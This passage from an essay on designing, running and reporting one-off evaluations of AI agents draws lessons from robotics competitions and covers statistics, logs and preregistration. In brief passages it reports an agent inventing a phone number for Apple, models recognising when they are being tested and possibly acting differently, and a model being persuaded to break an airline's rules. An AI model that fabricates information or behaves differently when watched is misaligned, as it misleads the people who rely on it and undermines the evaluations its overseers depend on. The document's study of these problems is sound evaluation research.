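Ability and conduct are also hard to separate in a single run. In the iPhone app experiment, the team told the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. Kapoor and colleagues concede that this may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for one. The false number is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would fill in a form for an ordinary user.

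Research in 2026 provides more evidence about whether models recognise tests than about what they do next. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which nine frontier models had to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The highest score on agent tasks was 0.95, which means that if the model were shown one random record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* itself measures only recognition, because methods for measuring whether models act on it are still immature.

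*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs that all six open-weight models it studied distinguished tests from other situations, although the signs were not always strong. The paper also states that capability benchmarks, like safety benchmarks, assume that behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in use. If a model works more carefully under test, it will succeed less often in ordinary use, so its test results will overstate its reliability. They can still show that the agent can do the task, as long as someone has checked how it did it.

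### Reading the records

Atkeson and colleagues had to explain the failures at the DARPA finals from memories and videos, and even the well-organised RoCKIn competition did not record every run completely. Ortega and colleagues report that some competitions now record and share their data, but many papers on robot experiments still leave out details needed to reproduce the results.

An agent's scaffold can record every command, reply and error. In the app experiment, the record also included screenshots and the model's written reasoning. These records make it much easier to follow the roboticists' advice to look for the cause of a failure instead of just counting it.

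However, agents' logs are far too long to read in full. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. Reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 60 years to finish them, assuming that four tokens make three words. At that rate, the log of a single long task can take several years to read.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a sample of runs, including successful ones that took suspiciously few steps. This is sensible for a benchmark with thousands of runs, but an evaluator with one very long run can only sample parts of it and may miss the step that mattered.

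Models can help with the reading. Kirgis and colleagues used two models to look for faults in 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench, then checked the results by hand. Half the tasks were faulty, for example because the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Someone who tested an agent once on a faulty task could easily have blamed the agent for the evaluator's mistake. But the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were less likely to notice faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't have.

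GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 results, but in the logs, simulated customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules.

Models that read logs make mistakes too, and having them read millions of tokens repeatedly is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the original task. They also claim that closely reading a few logs is more informative than running the agent more times, but don't test this. Reading a log may explain why an agent failed, but an evaluator needs more runs to learn how often it fails.

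A software agent's log can seem complete and still have gaps. The agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its choice.

A log can't always replace another run, either. Sarkar kept a record of 27 attempts in which a DeepSeek model returned no usable answer, and suspects that the testing software stopped waiting too soon. The service has since withdrawn the model, so Sarkar can't rerun the attempts with a longer wait.

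## How should a one-off evaluation be designed and reported?

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can redo a badly planned test of it. The decisions evaluators make before a run starts mostly determine what it can prove. Roboticists have worked on such decisions for years, and RoCKIn, a European project that held competitions in 2014 and 2015, shows in some detail how a competition can be more like an experiment.

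### Whole tasks and single abilities

RoCKIn's organisers used two kinds of test. A task benchmark gave a whole robot a job that needed several abilities at once. In one, a person playing an elderly woman named Granny Annie called the robot to her room and asked it to operate devices in the flat and bring her things. A functionality benchmark tested one ability, such as recognising objects, and depended as little as possible on the robot's other abilities.

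Lima, Nardi and colleagues (2016), in *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League*, use grasping to explain the difference between testing a whole task and testing one ability. A robot that has to drive to a table, find an object and pick it up may fail because it stopped in the wrong place or misjudged the object's shape. To test the grasp alone, organisers can put the robot in a known position and give it exact information about the object. But a robot can pass every such test and still fail at the whole task because its parts work badly together, so RoCKIn used both kinds of test.

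With both sets of scores, researchers can ask how much each ability contributes to a task. Lima and colleagues borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among partners. The abilities join the robot one at a time, and the value of an ability is the average rise in the score when it joins, taken over every possible order:

Φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ν(C ∪ {i}) − ν(C)]

Here *n* is the number of abilities, the sum covers all *n*! orders in which they can join, C is the set of abilities that joined before *i*, and ν is the score with a given set of abilities.

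An evaluator can use the same method to divide credit between a model and its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 40% with the Provider Adapter, which is a guess. Changing the harness would then add 32.2 points if done before the change of model and 37.2 if done after it, an average of 34.7. The change of model would get the remaining 57.4 points. The calculation needs all four scores, so an evaluator who wants to divide the credit has to plan to run both models with both harnesses.

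### Rules, referees and records

RoCKIn's rulebooks specified each arena's layout, size, wall materials and objects, including the furniture and plants, so that another laboratory could build a copy. They left other details open, such as the robots' sensors. Amigoni and colleagues count an ability as stable if it persists when these unspecified details change.

For each task, the organisers drew up three lists beforehand: achievements, penalties and disqualifying acts. A robot's rank depended first on how many achievements it reached, such as understanding a command or bringing the right object. Penalties, for instance for dropping something or bumping into furniture, only separated robots with the same number of achievements, so they could not put a robot that completed a task below one that completed part of it. Time broke any remaining ties. A disqualifying act, such as hitting Granny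 Annie, put the robot in the lowest class.

Software called a referee box did part of the judging. In the object test, it chose the objects at random, signalled the robot to start and waited for its answer. In the speech test, the same person spoke to every team's robot. A human referee still enforced the rules and could stop a dangerous robot with a red button.

The organisers also required teams to record what their robots sensed and decided, while cameras in the arena tracked the robots' actual positions. Comparing the two records can show whether a robot failed because it was wrong about its own position. Amigoni and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the data helped teams fix bugs.

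The design still had gaps. The referee box could not detect whether a robot had hit someone or grasped an object properly. There were too few runs for a statistical analysis, and only the best run counted. In *Foreword*, their introduction to a book about the project, the outside experts Saffiotti and van der Zant describe considerable progress between 2014 and 2015 but call even the top robots relatively brittle. When a robot failed to grasp an object, it almost always carried on without detecting the error until the whole task failed. Wireless network glitches also badly affected several robots. The two experts recommended long or repeated experiments under less favourable conditions.

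The project's successor, the European Robotics League, required teams to enter at least two tournaments a year, either at a large event or in a laboratory whose arena met the specifications. The ranking used each team's two best tournaments, so a team could no longer rank well on the strength of one lucky weekend. However, if a team entered five tournaments, its three worst results still didn't count.

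### Sending code instead of robots

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition to which teams did not bring their own drones. They wrote control software in a simulator, and the organisers flew it on small drones in Toronto. The drones had to pass through a series of gates without hitting anything. Because every team used the same type of drone in the same room, no team could win through better hardware. The organisers had first checked the simulator by flying seven test programs thirty times each, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than five centimetres on average.

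The competition had four simulated levels and one real flight. The three finalist teams, USTC, Ekuflie and H², finished in a different order in each part. This table ranks them on safety and speed alone.

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two easier simulated levels | USTC | Ekuflie | H² |
| Two harder simulated levels | Ekuflie | H² | USTC |
| Real flight | H² | USTC | Ekuflie |

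H² won overall with 150 points, mainly because the organisers also gave points for using little data and computing time, and H² came first on that every time. Without those points, Ekuflie would have won with 65, ahead of USTC with 60 and H² with 50. An organiser who chose the formula after seeing the results could have made any of the three teams the winner.

The simulator set no limit on computing time, so Ekuflie's program could plan at length there. In the real flight it ran out of time, fell back on a cautious approach and took about 21 seconds, while H² took about 11. An agent that practises without a budget or time limit may likewise depend on resources it won't have in the evaluation.

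Test results from different places are hard to compare even when everyone follows the same instructions. Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, cite a study in which performance varied by 20% when two laboratories ran the same robot experiment. They recommend that each laboratory run an established system alongside the new one and report only how the two compare. An evaluator of agents can do the same by running last year's model alongside this year's, if the provider still offers the older model. Both agents then face the same conditions, even if a website has changed or a useful answer has appeared online since last year.

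### Blind comparisons and early stopping

Researchers who test robot policies, the trained programs that turn camera images into movements, now use stricter methods than most competitions did. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real-world runs by the Toyota Research Institute, whose blind trials of fifty runs per condition were described earlier. The runs tested whether a policy first trained on more than 500 tasks would learn a particular task better than one trained on that task alone.

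Each bundle of runs had one starting arrangement of the objects, and every policy ran from it once, in random order. Any change in the room's light during the afternoon therefore affected all the policies about equally. Before each run, the evaluator put the objects back in place by matching the live camera image to a picture of the desired scene. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't help a favourite by placing a cup slightly closer.

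Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the first evaluator about success in 2.3% of cases, and about individual questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, in 6.3%. An error rate of 2% hardly matters in an average over fifty runs, but one such error reverses the result of a one-off evaluation.

The policy with broad practice did better overall. Success rates showed a clear difference on two of five complicated new tasks, while scores for partial progress showed a clear difference on four. The researchers note that, unlike their test for success rates, their test for partial scores doesn't strictly limit false alarms to 5%. They also disclose that, after the evaluation was over, they found an error in how they had prepared some training data.

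For success rates they used a sequential test, which examines the results one pair at a time and can stop early. An ordinary test used this way would declare false winners too often. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents after each tenth of the planned runs and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of declaring a false winner rises to about 19%, because there are ten chances for a gap to appear by luck. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, so that the total risk stays at 5%.

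Stopping early can save a lot of money. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that one sequential test, STEP, needs up to 32% fewer runs than earlier procedures. Other methods, which also use partial scores, reduce the work by up to 70% compared with tests that wait for all the results. The survey also reports that papers on robot hands typically give results from 10 to 20 runs per condition without any margin of error, so many researchers have yet to adopt even the ordinary methods. *RoboColosseum* also proposes saving money by using expensive runs to compare pairs of systems whose order is still in doubt.

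### Writing the plan before the run

Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators to be specific about what they measure and what it implies. Evaluators can go further by registering the evaluation in advance, which means publishing a dated plan before the run that counts. Readers can then check that the claim didn't change once the result was known.

An evaluator repeating the C compiler project with a newer model might plan to test the claim that sixteen agents, with a named model and scaffold, a fixed set of tests and no internet access, can write a compiler that builds a named version of Linux that boots. The plan should also specify whether the agents may use GCC's assembler and linker, because this may explain why the two published tests of the original compiler had different outcomes. If the claim is instead about how long agents can work productively, the plan should say so, and the evaluator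 doesn't need to compare the compiler with GCC.

The budget needs a limit on both money and time, say $20,000 and two weeks. Without one, an evaluator can keep extending the run until the agents succeed, and never has to record a failure. The plan should also list what would end the run early, such as the agents declaring that they have finished or doing something dangerous. An evaluator who plans several runs also has to fix the number in advance or choose a sequential test.

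RoCKIn's three lists are a convenient model for the scoring. For the compiler, the achievements could be a series of programs it has to build, ending with Linux. Penalties could cover features that don't work, and copying an existing compiler would disqualify the agents. If the plan for the iPhone app experiment had listed false statements to Apple as disqualifying, the invented phone number would have turned that success into a failure.

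Interventions need similar rules. People might restart a crashed scaffold or solve a CAPTCHA without affecting the result, but a hint about the task or a change to the tests during the run would mean that the agent succeeded only with help. Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to document when, why and how people step in. The exact wording of what people tell the agent matters too, since "try the login details you already have" may be a hint or encouragement. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest having a second agent watch for mistakes as they happen. If somebody acts on one of its warnings, that is also an intervention.

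The evaluator should use dry runs to find faults in the set-up, report how many dry runs there were, and freeze the scaffold afterwards. Once the counted run begins, its result stands, even if a small change would have prevented an embarrassing failure. Some faults, such as a power cut, justify starting again. The plan should list these faults, and someone who doesn't know how the run was going should decide whether one occurred. Otherwise evaluators may blame technical faults only when the agent does badly.

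An outside judge should decide whether the agent succeeded, preferably without knowing which model did the work. The judge can also keep part of the test secret until the end, for example by choosing the last few programs that the compiler has to build. Registration alone doesn't stop a developer from trying a task twenty times in private and registering only when success seems certain. A secret part makes those private attempts less useful but can't prevent them. Having an independent group run the agent protects readers better.

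The final report should list every attempt after registration, including any the evaluator abandoned, with the full cost of each. The total should include dry runs and staff time. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend publishing the logs so that other people can look for errors the evaluators missed. Logs may contain passwords or solutions to tasks that someone wants to reuse, so an evaluator may have to remove some passages or delay publication, but the judge should still see the complete logs.

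### What a comparison costs

A well-planned comparison can still be too small. The usual way to choose the number of runs is a power calculation, where power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two agents with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, the number of runs for each agent is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

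Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives a power of 80%. For rates of 50% and 70%, the numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so each agent needs about 93 runs. The table shows the cost of testing both agents if each run costs about as much as the iPhone app experiment or the C compiler.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per agent | Total at $1,000 a run | Total at $20,000 a run |
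|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 388 | $776,000 | $15.5 million |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | $186,000 | $3.7 million |
| 50% and 80% | 39 | $78,000 | $1.6 million |
| 50% and 90% | 20 | $40,000 | $800,000 |

Halving the difference between two agents' success rates makes it about four times as expensive to tell them apart. If a sequential method reduced the number of runs by the full 70%, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one would take about 28 runs per agent and cost $56,000 or $1.1 million, depending on the cost per run.

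Some of the expense is avoidable. Developing and submitting the iPhone app cost $25, so 186 runs without the constant checks for Apple's reply would cost $4,650. The obstacle would then be the burden on Apple's reviewers, who would have to deal with 186 pointless apps.

Benchmarks need far fewer repetitions because each run already contains many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500 coding problems, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 are enough to detect a difference of one point. Nine runs contain 4,500 attempts, which makes them a much larger experiment than nine attempts at a single task.

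### Claims that ten runs can support

Most evaluators can't pay for 93 runs of a long task, but they can choose a claim that fewer runs can support. The next table is based on a 5% risk of error wherever chance is involved, and on the assumptions that the runs are independent and that the evaluator reports all of them.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task under these conditions | One success that a judge has checked |
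| The agent doesn't always succeed | One failure |
| The agent succeeds more than half the time | At least 9 successes in 10 runs |
| The agent succeeds at least 74% of the time | 10 successes in 10 runs |
| The agent succeeds less than 26% of the time | No successes in 10 runs |
| One agent is more reliable than another | A gap of six successes, with 10 runs each |

In the last row, a gap of five is enough only if one agent succeeds in every run or the other fails in every run. Ten runs each are therefore almost useless for comparing similar agents. If the true success rates are 50% and 70%, the difference will be statistically significant only about 5% of the time, and the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one about 24% of the time.

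From a single run, the evaluator can make only one of the first two claims and describe how the agent worked, as far as the log shows it. The evaluator can also report the cost of that attempt, but can't reliably estimate the cost of a success, which depends on how often attempts fail.

Partial scores help when the question is how far agents get. If the evaluator divides the task into twenty checkpoints, ten runs give ten scores out of twenty, and two agents may differ clearly even if neither ever finishes. The evaluator has to choose the checkpoints before the runs, because anyone who has seen the logs can pick ones that favour a particular agent.

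### Restarting from saved points

An evaluator can save a software agent's files and conversation halfway through a run and start several copies from there, so each copy costs only as much as the second half. If the C compiler's costs were spread evenly over the run, one full run and nine restarts from the midpoint would cost $110,000, compared with $200,000 for ten full runs. Making the nine restarts from the 90% point instead would bring the total to $38,000.

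The outcomes of the copies show how much luck remains after the saved point. They can't show how much luck went into reaching it. In symbols, if *Y* is the outcome and *S* the state of the work at the saved point,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The first term on the right is the variation among copies that start from the same state, averaged over all the states the agent might have reached. The second is the variation between those states. Restarts from one saved point can be used to estimate the variation for that state, but not the variation between states.

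Suppose an agent chooses between two designs in its first hour, picking each equally often. The good design succeeds in 90% of runs and the bad one in 10%, so the agent succeeds in 50% of runs overall. An evaluator who repeatedly restarts a run from a point after the agent has chosen the good design will see about nine successes in ten and may conclude that the agent is reliable. The variance in success across full runs is 0.25, but the variance across the restarted runs is only 0.09, because they leave out the 0.16 that comes from the choice of design.

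Early choices may often matter this much. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same coding agent always diverged within the first 1%. They didn't study restarts, and many early differences are harmless. But every run restarted from the midpoint keeps the choices made before it, including any harmful ones.

A better plan combines fresh runs with restarts, though spending the whole budget on fresh runs can be better still. For $200,000, an evaluator could buy either ten full compiler runs or four full runs with three restarts of each from its midpoint. The second option gives sixteen outcomes, but those that share a first half are partly redundant. If ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from the first half, the sixteen outcomes estimate the success rate as precisely as 16 ÷ (1 + 3ρ) independent runs. In the example with two designs, ρ is 0.64, so they are equivalent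 to about five and a half independent runs, and ten full runs would have been a better use of the money. Restarts are the better buy only if ρ is below 0.2, and an evaluator may not know ρ until the runs are over.

Restarts are more useful for finding out where a run went wrong. If copies started from the 40% point usually succeed and copies started from the 60% point always fail, the agent probably made a decisive mistake in between, and reviewers can read that part of the log first. Evaluators should choose the saved points in advance, for example at every tenth of the budget, and report restarts separately so that a success after a restart isn't counted as a success from the beginning.

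### Do strict rules remove the realism?

A rulebook may seem to defeat the purpose of long, messy tasks, which evaluators turned to partly because benchmarks had become too tidy. At RoboCup, for example, a team complained that lines were two millimetres too wide. A strict plan might also have ruled out some of the most informative projects. Carlini kept changing the tests while his agents were writing the compiler, and if he had frozen the tests, the agents might have stayed stuck on the Linux kernel.

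Much of this objection disappears if the rules constrain the evaluator, not the task. A plan can fix the claim, the budget and the judge while the agent still has to handle the live internet, slow reviewers and websites that change overnight. Saffiotti and van der Zant took a similar view of RoCKIn's unreliable wireless network. They thought that a dependable robot should cope with a poor connection and that competitions should test whether it can.

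RoboArena, the network of seven institutions that compares robot policies, provides some evidence that evaluators can choose their own tasks and still make strict comparisons (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). Each evaluator could choose any scene and any task, but had to run two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were, and say which did better and why. After 612 such comparisons, the resulting ranking of seven policies was closer to a reference ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

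The reference ranking came from running all seven policies on every task the evaluators chose, 4,284 runs in total. This favours RoboArena, because its comparisons used the same tasks, and two of the seven runs on each task were part of the comparison itself. The fixed test was judged on how well it predicted results on tasks it didn't include. Still, a test of a general-purpose robot should predict results on tasks that other people choose. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators so much freedom makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, to learn whether a policy depends on it.

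Carlini's project needs a different approach, because nobody could have written the final tests before the agents got stuck. An evaluator in his position can label the run as exploratory and report it as fully as he did. To test the claim that agents can do the work without an expert adjusting the tests during the run, anyone can then freeze the finished tests and the scaffold, register the claim and start sixteen new agents from scratch. This would cost about another $20,000.
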